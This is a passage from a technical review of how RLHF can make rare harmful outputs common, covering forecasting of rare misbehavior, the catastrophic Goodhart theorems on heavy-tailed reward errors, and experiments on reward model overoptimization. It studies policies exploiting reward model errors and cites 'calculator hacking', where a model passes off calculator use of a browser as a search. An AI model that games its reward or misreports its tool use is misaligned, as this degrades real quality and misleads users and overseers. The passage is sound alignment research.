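Developers can also look for bad behavior directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an earlier model and having a new model write the next reply. Its predictions of how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Such a test would easily detect a behavior that had reached 0.16% of responses, provided someone had thought to check for it or an audit flagged it. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and its estimates for more common behaviors can also be far off. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool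 as a calculator and presents this as a search, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, have tried to forecast rarer behavior by extrapolation. They use a query's elicitation probability, its probability of producing a bad output, which can be measurable even if no sampled output is bad. From a few hundred test queries, they take the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability P to a score, −log(−log P). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the log of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

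They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, and the queries in both came from the same distribution.

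Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain that these forecasts usually err on the high side, which is the safer direction. The forecasts can be too low when the test set contains no prompts from a small group with a much higher failure rate than the rest. This is a serious limitation for the developer, since training could easily change behavior on such a group. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a small gridworld agent and a language model guarding a password so that their failures became easier to forecast, but they present both experiments as proofs of concept.

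Later methods estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for a particular token being the model's top choice. It uses a setting introduced in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*.

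In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models write far too much and how often ten of them fall into repetition. Their method needs no access to a model's internals, and they used as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are artificial, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. None of these methods yet lets a developer reliably estimate the frequency in deployment of an arbitrary behavior as rare as one in a billion.

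### Why would training favor a rare output?

The rare-event formula shows that a small KL divergence permits a rare harmful output to become much more common, but it gives no reason to expect that training will have this effect. Theory supports the objection that it won't unless the reward favors that output. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, under the optimal policy for a KL-penalized objective, a behavior becomes more common on a prompt exactly when it correlates positively, under the base model, with the exponentiated reward. For a behavior with probability q, the size of the change contains a factor of q(1 − q), so an ordinary reward advantage hardly changes a rare behavior's probability in absolute terms.

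The optimal-policy formula given by Korbak and colleagues shows how large a reward advantage a rare output needs to become common. Suppose for simplicity that all other responses score the same. An advantage of 7.4β then raises a one-in-a-million output to about 0.16% of responses, and 13.8β raises it to half. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses the term "tail reweighting" for this effect, in which a rare behavior can quickly become common once its reward advantage offsets its low starting probability. In real training, other high-scoring responses gain probability too, so the rare output has to outscore them as well.

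Training also has to come across the output. A run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output even once. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models that solve text puzzles. A familiar tool usually works, but sometimes the model has to switch to another. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the training text, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Instead, the runs reduced its remaining probability by between a quarter and a half. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) suggests that larger-scale training has a similar limit. It examined the positions where reinforcement learning had changed a model's next-token probabilities most. With one training method, only about 5% of the tuned model's top choices at those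 positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and with another, almost none did. However, individual tokens are only a rough guide, because a very rare response can consist entirely of fairly likely tokens.

So the objection is right about most rare outputs in most runs. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 puzzle runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. And a model doesn't always have to try an action to learn it. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the puzzle rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure, which carried over to that rule. These models had at most 85 million parameters and trained without a KL penalty, so the size of the effect may not transfer to preference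 training. Still, a developer can't rule out a rise in some rare behavior just because it never appeared in the training samples.

Rewards also favor odd outputs by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a sudden increase in mentions of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's answers to a reward signal used in training its "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit.

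Goblins are a very low-stakes training error. A harmful output would spread in the same way only if the reward model overrated it by many times β, which is much more plausible if reward errors are heavy-tailed.

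## Heavy-tailed reward errors and the catastrophic Goodhart theorems

The reward error on a response is its proxy reward minus its true utility, X = U − V. Most errors may be small, but the effect of optimizing the proxy depends heavily on how quickly larger errors become rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove six theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their main result is that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large ones become rarer slowly, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, while its true utility is no better than the base model's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

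### Heavy and light tails

Let q(t) be the probability that a response from the base model scores above t. The score is heavy-tailed if q(t) eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, meaning that e^(at) · q(t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive a. The score is light-tailed if q(t) falls at least as fast as e^(−at) for some positive a.

A power law such as q(t) = t^−3, for t ≥ 1, is heavy-tailed because e^(at) eventually outgrows t³ for any a > 0. A normal distribution is light-tailed because its tail falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). The probability that a response scores above 100 is one in a million under the power law, about one in 10^43 under an exponential tail, e^−t, and about one in 10^2174 under a standard normal distribution.

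The tail depends on the base model as well as the reward model, since q(t) is a probability under the base model. A language model with a finite context window can write only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

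### Theorem 1: a high mean at almost no cost

Theorem 1 covers any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

To construct this distribution, the proof shifts the scores so that their mean is zero, then uses a number c larger than M and a threshold t larger than c. It raises the total probability of scores above t from q(t) to c/t and lowers the total probability of all other scores to 1 − c/t, without changing the relative odds within either group.

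This moves a probability of c/t − q(t) from scores that average less than zero to scores that average more than t. The mean therefore rises by more than

(c/t − q(t)) · t = c − t·q(t).

Because the original mean is finite, t·q(t) goes to zero as t grows, and in the limit the rise is at least c.

The KL divergence is the two-outcome formula used earlier for rare events. The part for scores up to t goes to zero, because their total probability approaches 1 both before and after the change. The part for scores above t is

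(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / q(t) ] ≤ (c/t) · ln[ 1 / q(t) ],

where the inequality holds because c/t is less than 1. This is where the heavy tail comes in. For any positive a, q(t) is eventually larger than e^(−at), so ln[1/q(t)] is eventually smaller than at, and the whole expression is smaller than ca. Since a can be as small as one likes, the KL divergence goes to zero.

The table works this out for c = 10, with the power-law tail and with an exponential one.

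| Tail under the base model | Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | Rise in mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t^−3 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| t^−3 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| e^−t | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.94 |
| e^−t | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.00 |

(The power law's mean rises by 15 rather than 10 because its scores above t average 1.5t.) In every row the KL divergence is roughly (10/t) · ln[1/q(t)]. For the power law, ln[1/q(t)] is 3·ln t, which grows far more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks as t grows. For the exponential tail, ln[1/q(t)] is t, and the divergence approaches 10 nats. For a normal tail it is about t²/2, so the divergence grows without limit, reaching about 5,000 nats at t = 1,000. Other ways of raising the mean of a light-tailed score can require less divergence, but there is still a minimum.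 With the exponential tail, a rise of 10 takes at least 7.6 nats.

The gain in mean score can also grow while the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution whose tail falls like t^−3. They raise the probability of scores above t to t^−0.8 instead of c/t. With the power law in the table, this raises the mean by about 1.5 · t^0.2, which grows without limit as t increases, while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

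Researchers who study financial risk had met the same problem earlier. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) asked how large expected losses could be if the true distribution lay within a fixed KL divergence of an assumed one. They found that if the assumed distribution has a tail heavier than exponential, any KL limit above zero allows distributions with an infinite mean. For example, suppose a mixture draws from the t^−3 power law 99% of the time and from a power law with the tail 1/t, which has an infinite mean, 1% of the time. The mixture also has an infinite mean, but its KL divergence from the t^−3 power law is at most 0.009 nats, which is less than the 0.01 nats per response in the developer's second run.

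Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a selection procedure draws n samples, returns the highest-scoring one with probability 1/ln n, and otherwise returns one at random. They state their result for mutual information, a related quantity, but it carries over to KL divergence from the base model, which stays below 1 nat for every n. If a score exceeds s with probability e^(−√s), the mean score is 2 under the base model, but the procedure raises it to about 17 when n is a million and about 31 when n is a trillion. Occasional use of an ordinary selection method can therefore increase the average reward without limit while KL divergence stays bounded.

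### Light-tailed utility and the step to language models

Theorem 2 gives the opposite result for quantities that are light-tailed under the base model. The Donsker–Varadhan bound limits how far the mean of such a quantity can rise at a given KL divergence, and that limit goes to zero as the KL divergence does. A KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, which raised the power law's mean by 15, can raise the mean of an exponential score by only about 0.025.

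Both theorems are about distributions of numbers, and Theorem 3 connects them to the token probabilities that a language model controls. We can multiply the base model's probability of every complete response that scores above t by one factor, and its probability of every other response by another, so that the scores are distributed as in Theorem 1. Responses with equal scores keep the same relative odds, so the KL divergence between the new and original response distributions equals that between their score distributions.

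The last step is to turn the new distribution into a policy that writes one token at a time. At each position, the policy gives each token its probability of coming next under the new distribution, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities over a response equals the response's probability under the new distribution. If the KL divergence for the whole response is small, the average per token is even smaller.

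The construction relies on each added token having a deterministic result and on the reward depending only on the finished text. Ordinary text generation meets both conditions. An agent that calls tools or deals with people doesn't fully meet them, because it can choose its actions but not the probabilities of what happens next, so Theorem 3 as proved doesn't cover it.

Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3. Suppose true utility is light-tailed and reward errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. Then there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity as their KL divergence goes to zero (Theorem 3), and the true utility of those policies approaches a value no higher than the base model's (Theorem 2). Neither theorem requires the errors to be independent of the utility.

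### What "catastrophic" means

True utility does not collapse in Corollary 1, although the word "catastrophic" suggests that it does. A reader objected to the term in a discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier online post by Kwa and Thomas. The reader pointed out that doing no better than without optimization only means returning to the starting point, and worried that a company might take the theorem as proof that the worst case does no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns a new task completely loses an old one but doesn't do much worse than chance on it, and that ending up with a model no more aligned than its base model after alignment training is already a bad outcome for the developer.

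The objection is fair as far as the name goes. In Corollary 1, a developer with a well-tested base model mainly loses the improvement that training was supposed to bring. The log is also misleading, because the reward has risen by 15 while the utility has hardly moved.

In the t = 1,000,000 example, average utility barely changes because the new policy rarely writes the overrated responses. Their probability is one in 10^18 under the base model and one in 100,000 under the new policy. If V follows a normal distribution and these are the worst responses the base model can write, they would average about nine standard deviations below its mean. Writing them once in 100,000 responses would then lower average utility by less than a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation.

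The calculation depends on the lower tail of V, because a small KL divergence is compatible with unlimited average harm only if that tail is heavy. The definition of a heavy tail given above concerns high scores only, which is why utility in Corollary 1 ends up "no higher" than the base model's. To rule out a large fall, Theorem 2 has to apply to −V as well, which requires the probability of extremely bad outcomes to fall at least exponentially with their severity. The probability of large financial losses often falls more slowly. Suppose that the probability of a loss greater than t is t^−3, and that the reward model mistakes each of these losses for an equally large gain. Moving probability onto the losses above 1,000,000 then raises average proxy reward by 15 and lowers average utility by 15, again with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. Increasing c can make both changes arbitrarily large.

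### When better proxy reward does mean better utility

Theorem 4 covers a favorable case, in which utility and error are both light-tailed and utility has no upper limit. The true utility of the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective then goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The formal statement omits the independence of utility and error, but Kwa and colleagues list it as a requirement in their discussion.

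The optimal policy reweights the base model's outputs by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base model, the error factor e^(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V. Utility V then has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized it directly with the same β, and the errors only add to the KL divergence.

If V and X are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, then at β = 0.5 the KL divergence is 10 nats and proxy reward rises by 10, of which 2 is utility and 8 is error. Although most of the gain is error, utility keeps rising as β falls.

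Theorem 4 requires the error to have finite exponential moments of every size, which is a stricter condition than the word "light" implies. Normal distributions meet this condition, but exponential ones do not. If the error has the tail e^−t, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite once β is 1 or less, so there is no optimal policy whose limit one could take.

### Selecting for high reward

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a cruder form of optimization that keeps only the base model's responses whose proxy reward is at least t, and lets t grow. Both theorems assume that error and utility are independent.

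By Theorem 5, the average utility of the selected responses returns to the base model's average if errors are subexponential and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is large. The tail of utility V must be lighter than the tail of error X by more than a factor of t, meaning that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p > 1.

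Theorem 6 shows that average utility goes to infinity if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal errors. The only requirements on utility are a finite mean and no upper limit, so its tail can have any shape.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the contrast by comparing ways to reach a high total. If X and V are both standard normal, a total of 10 is far more likely to come from 5 + 5 than from 10 + 0, because the joint densities are proportional to e^−25 and e^−50. If both have densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), a total of 100 is more likely to come from 100 + 0 than from 50 + 50, because the joint densities are proportional to e^−10 and about e^−14. With heavy tails, one component supplies nearly the whole total, and it is the error if errors have the heavier tail.

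The proof of Theorem 5 makes this precise by dividing the values of V into ranges. For moderate values of V, the error's tail is so flat that selection hardly favors one value over another. If errors have the tail t^−3 and the threshold is 1,000, a response with V = 3 is only 0.9% more likely to pass than one with V = 0. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 10, it is about 170 billion times more likely to pass. Utility could still rise if many selected responses combined a large V with a large X, or had a V close to t, but the conditions on the tails make both cases too rare to matter.

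Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection for n up to 65,536. V had a standard deviation of 2 and X, in most cases, had a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in proxy reward came from real quality. With normal errors, the utility of the selected sample kept rising with n. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first, then began to decline when n was between 100 and 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, utility never rose clearly above zero.

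These selection results show that very strong optimization can achieve nothing, but they involve large KL divergences. Keeping only the top fraction q of responses gives a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so a threshold that one response in a billion passes takes about 20.7 nats. Theorem 1, by contrast, shows that a tiny KL divergence doesn't rule out an enormous proxy reward.

### Why independence matters

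Real reward errors are unlikely to be independent of utility. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's ordinary mistakes might resemble random noise, but a proposal designed to manipulate the expert would produce a large error because it is bad.

A counterexample in a footnote of *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that it is not enough for errors to average zero and have light tails at every level of utility. Let utility V follow a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, let the error X be normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2; otherwise, let X be zero. The reward model is then unbiased at every level of utility and has no error on the best responses.

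Yet selecting for high proxy reward no longer brings high utility. A total of 100 could come from V = 100 with no error, or from an ordinary V and an error of about 99. The second is far more probable because the error's standard deviation is twice as large. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average utility as 0, but it is 1, because a higher V requires a smaller, more probable error, so V concentrates at the upper edge of its range. Their conclusion still holds, since average utility levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. At a threshold of 100, average utility is about 0.96. It would be about 20 if the same normal errors had applied to every response.

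Making the reward model perfect on the best responses reduced the benefit of optimizing by a factor of about 20. With independent errors, excellent responses score highest partly because the reward model overrates some of them too. Without that overrating, they score below mediocre responses that the reward model overrates. The KL-penalized objective has the same problem, because the optimal policy's average utility approaches 1 as β goes to zero. Light tails alone therefore don't guarantee that optimizing the proxy reward more strongly will help.

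### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) classifies the possible outcomes of selection in more detail, using the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the average goal among the selected options first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to where it started. By their rule of thumb, if proxy and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may already do more harm than good. Selecting the top 14% corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2 nats.

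Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, pay more attention to the goal itself and distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Power-law goal with independent normal errors |
| Benign | The proxy's correlation with the goal goes to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Independent normal goal and errors |
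| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Normal goal with independent power-law errors |
| Strong | The average goal approaches its minimum | Errors that are largest when the goal is low |

In this scheme, the outcome of Theorem 5 counts as only weak, although Kwa and Thomas call it catastrophic. The case of an evenly spread goal with power-law errors also counts as weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong.

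The strong outcome requires errors to depend on the goal in a harmful way. In the main example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors become likely only when the goal is close to its minimum of 0. If the errors have the tail t^−3, responses with errors above 10 have an average goal of about 0.001. Heavier error tails are usually worse, but here a lighter power-law tail makes the goal fall faster, because errors of a given size occur only at lower values of the goal.

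Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that dependence between normal goals and normal errors leaves the outcome benign, provided the goal varies more than the error. The proviso matters. In their formula, the average goal among options that score above m is approximately

m · (Var V + Cov) / (Var V + Var X + 2·Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of goal and error. If the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the fraction equals −0.25, and the goal falls without limit as m grows. The same numbers can be put into the KL-penalized objective. At 10 nats, the optimal policy raises average proxy reward by about 6.3 and lowers average utility by about 1.6 standard deviations, even though every tail is light.

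El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse outcomes. As selection gets stricter, the goal's average value goes to minus infinity. Any finite KL limit would still cap the damage, because the goal's lower tail is exponential. The average could fall by at most about 12.6 with a limit of 10 nats, and by at most about 0.025 with a limit of 0.0003 nats.

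Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a system's errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that its training objective leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, but acknowledge that the underlying results cover only specific families of distributions. The theorems assume particular tails and kinds of dependence without establishing how common these are, so the claim about a default needs separate evidence. Theorem 1 also complicates the remedy, because a limit on KL divergence doesn't effectively limit optimization when the reward is heavy-tailed.

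### Would training find these policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training would produce one. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective E[U] − β·KL has no maximum, so the policy that training produces depends on the algorithm, its settings and when training stops.

The penalized objective also does not favor a small KL divergence. In the example with t = 1,000, a policy that writes overrated responses 1% of the time gains 15 in proxy reward. A policy that writes only overrated responses gains about 1,500 and has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. With β = 0.1, the extra penalty is only about 2, so once a run had found these responses, the objective would strongly favor producing them constantly. In a per-token log of 1,000-token responses, the 20.7 nats would appear as only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues consider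 it more likely that reward and KL divergence both go to infinity than that the KL divergence shrinks to zero. If both go to infinity, utility might rise as well.

Kwa and colleagues think that the low-KL problem is more likely in some other setups. One is an objective that passes the average reward through a function with a ceiling. Once the average is near the ceiling, almost the only way left to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence, and utility then returns to the base model's level. (Putting a ceiling on each response's reward is different, since it removes the heavy tail altogether.)

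Another is a KL budget, or a penalty that a developer adjusts to hit a KL target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large those errors are. With a budget of 0.15 nats, exploiting errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses raises the average proxy reward by 15. Exploiting errors above 1,000,000 in 0.43% of responses uses the same budget and raises it by more than 6,000. If V has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, using the whole budget to improve real quality raises it by at most 0.55. Because rarer and more extreme errors increase the proxy reward more than better answers do, Kwa and colleagues expect utility to stay near the base model's level in this setup.

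Training also has to sample the overrated responses before it can reinforce them, as with any rare output. The example with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats uses responses with a probability of one in 10^18, and no training run samples anywhere near 10^18 responses. In 100,000 samples from the t^−3 distribution, the highest score is typically around 46. Raising the mean by 15 using only scores above 46 takes about 2 nats, several thousand times more than in the example. This estimate assumes that the policy learns only from the base model's outputs. In practice, the policy shifts toward high-scoring responses during the run and starts to sample some that the base model would almost never write.

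## Whether real reward models meet the conditions of the theorems

The catastrophic Goodhart theorems apply to a reward model only if its errors are heavy-tailed under the base model. Nobody can measure those errors directly, because that would require knowing the true utility of each response. Researchers can measure the tail of the proxy reward instead, and most of the tails they have measured look light. Yet true quality often eventually falls when a model is trained on a learned reward, so light tails alone don't prevent that decline.

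### What the tails look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's had one outlier and a somewhat longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. They then had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores for these looked approximately normal, with the longer tail on the low side. The second test is more relevant because the theorems concern the tail of the reward distribution for text sampled from the base model.

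One of their diagnostics was the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each top score to a threshold. If the tail is a power law t^−a, the estimate settles near 1/a as the threshold rises. On the Llama-written text it never settled. On random tokens it was about 0.2 for the highest scores, which would match a tail of t^−5, but Kwa and colleagues judge the whole pattern consistent with a light tail. The Hill estimator can miss heavy tails that are not power laws. For example, it drifts toward zero for the tail e^(−√s), which is heavy enough for Theorem 1. Comparing the scores directly with an exponential distribution is more informative here, and high scores on the Llama-written text thinned out faster than exponentially.

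A sample of 16,000 responses shows the tail only down to events with a probability of about one in 16,000, but the earlier examples of Theorem 1 relied on responses with probabilities of one in a billion or less. So Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of −1,340 under the base model, as mentioned earlier.

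Using that sequence in 1% of responses takes 13.35 nats and would hardly raise the average reward. Kwa and colleagues report a gain of 0.0257, but their formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. Their figure would be correct if the base model's average reward were −0.3329, so they probably dropped a minus sign. Either gain is tiny for that much KL divergence. Keeping only the top-scoring 1.6 responses in a million also takes 13.35 nats, but it raises the average by nearly five standard deviations if scores follow a normal distribution.

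Theorem 1 requires scores that grow faster than the negative log-probability of reaching them. The best sequence found by Kwa and colleagues scored 2.24, but it would have needed to score about 1,340 to reach even one unit of reward per nat. They acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so a stronger search might still find a heavy tail.

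*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports similar evidence from a larger and newer reward model. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed toward low scores, which a heavy upper tail would not typically produce, although four prompts are a small sample.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the reward tails for 500 prompts and finds a range from light to heavy. This doesn't conflict with the other results, because the paper defines "heavy-tailed" differently from the theorems. It first scales every reward to lie between 0 and 1, then calls a prompt heavy-tailed if many of the base model's responses score close to the maximum. A reward with a maximum of 1 cannot be heavy-tailed in the theorems' sense.

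### From light-tailed rewards to light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed proxy reward as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed too. The error could still be heavy-tailed if utility were also heavy-tailed and the two cancelled each other out, but they consider this unusual.

Such cancellation may be less unusual for bad outcomes. Suppose a coding assistant's rare mistakes cause losses with the tail t^−3, and the reward model gives those responses ordinary scores because the damage isn't visible in the text. The proxy reward is then light-tailed, but the error is as heavy-tailed as the losses. Training doesn't particularly favor these responses, since their scores are ordinary. But if they become more common for some other reason, a small KL divergence puts no useful limit on the expected loss, and measuring the reward model's tail doesn't reveal the risk.

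### Overoptimization without heavy tails

Overoptimization occurs when true utility falls as proxy reward continues to rise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the true utility. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on preference labels from this model, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

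Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at d = a/b. Since KL is the square of d, the whole gain has disappeared by the time the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4.

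Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores declined less.

In runs with different KL penalties, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer gets as much protection from monitoring the KL divergence and stopping in time as from penalizing it.

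More recent models also show overoptimization. Hsu and colleagues applied best-of-n to three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using mathematics and multiple-choice questions whose answers a program can check. As n grew to 1,024, accuracy typically rose and then declined, while proxy reward kept rising. Best-of-1,024 has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats. Over a 1,000-token response, that is less than 0.006 nats per token, which is below the 0.01 in the developer's first log, so overoptimization can occur at the level the developer logged.

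Quality can fall even when errors are light-tailed, because Theorem 4 guarantees rising utility only if the errors are also independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are not independent, since responses that the reward model overrates may have features that people dislike. They mention two other possible explanations for the fall in quality: a better search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

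Dependence between utility and error can explain why quality rises and then falls only if their relationship changes as scores get higher. When the two are jointly normal, average utility is a linear function of proxy reward, so more optimization either always helps or always hurts. Gao and colleagues suspected that the relationship does change, because the reward model becomes less reliable as optimization moves the policy away from the text the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favor length itself, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long. This kind of error can do serious harm without producing an extreme score.

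### Low average error

Testing a reward model and finding a tiny average error does not rule out such problems. The test measures errors on the base model's responses, and optimization changes how likely each response is.

Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on a class of bad responses, which the base model produces one time in a million and the reward model overrates by 13.8β. All other responses score the same. The average error on the base model's responses is then about 0.000014β, and a test on 10,000 pairs of them has a 2% chance of including a bad one. Yet the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective gives bad responses half the time, so its average error is 6.9β, about 500,000 times larger. This happens even though the errors are not heavy-tailed, since none exceeds 13.8β.

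A general inequality used by Hsu and colleagues shows what went wrong. The average error under a new policy is at most the root-mean-square error under the base model multiplied by the root-mean-square likelihood ratio. In this example the first factor is 0.0138β and the second is 500, and their product, 6.9β, equals the actual average error. Testing the reward model on the base model's outputs can show only that the first factor is small. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* derives an upper bound on best-of-n's shortfall in true reward, and that bound grows with the reward model's largest error, not its average error.

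The policy in the example has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, so it is not close to the base model. At 0.01 nats per response, the bad class could reach at most 0.16% of responses, and the average error at most about 0.022β. So if the maximum error is modest, keeping the KL divergence of whole responses small protects the developer even when the reward model has undetected blind spots.

### Heavy-tailed rewards in training experiments

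Zhang and colleagues tested KL penalties on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. They don't claim that ordinary reward models are heavy-tailed, and they note that open ones often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to follow instructions, then trained it for up to 1,500 steps with GRPO and β = 1. A 0.5-billion-parameter proxy supplied the rewards, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores on 128 held-out prompts.

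To create the heavy tail, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power κ and kept its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the tail exponent θ falls from 2 to 2/κ, which is 0.25 for κ = 8. The change preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would pick the same ones as before. But it affects a policy trained to maximize average reward, because a few top-scoring responses now dominate that average.

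With powers of 6, 8 and 10, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model, but the gold score rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, a stricter measure, avoided the collapse in the same setup.

However, the power transformation also increases the spread of the scores. If the original scores have a standard normal distribution, raising them to the eighth power gives a standard deviation of about 1,400. With β still at 1, the KL penalty is then much weaker relative to the reward, so part of the collapse may come from the weaker penalty rather than the shape of the tail. Also, the figures that Zhang and colleagues quote to show how heavy the tail had become mainly describe the very low scores, whereas the theorems concern the high ones.

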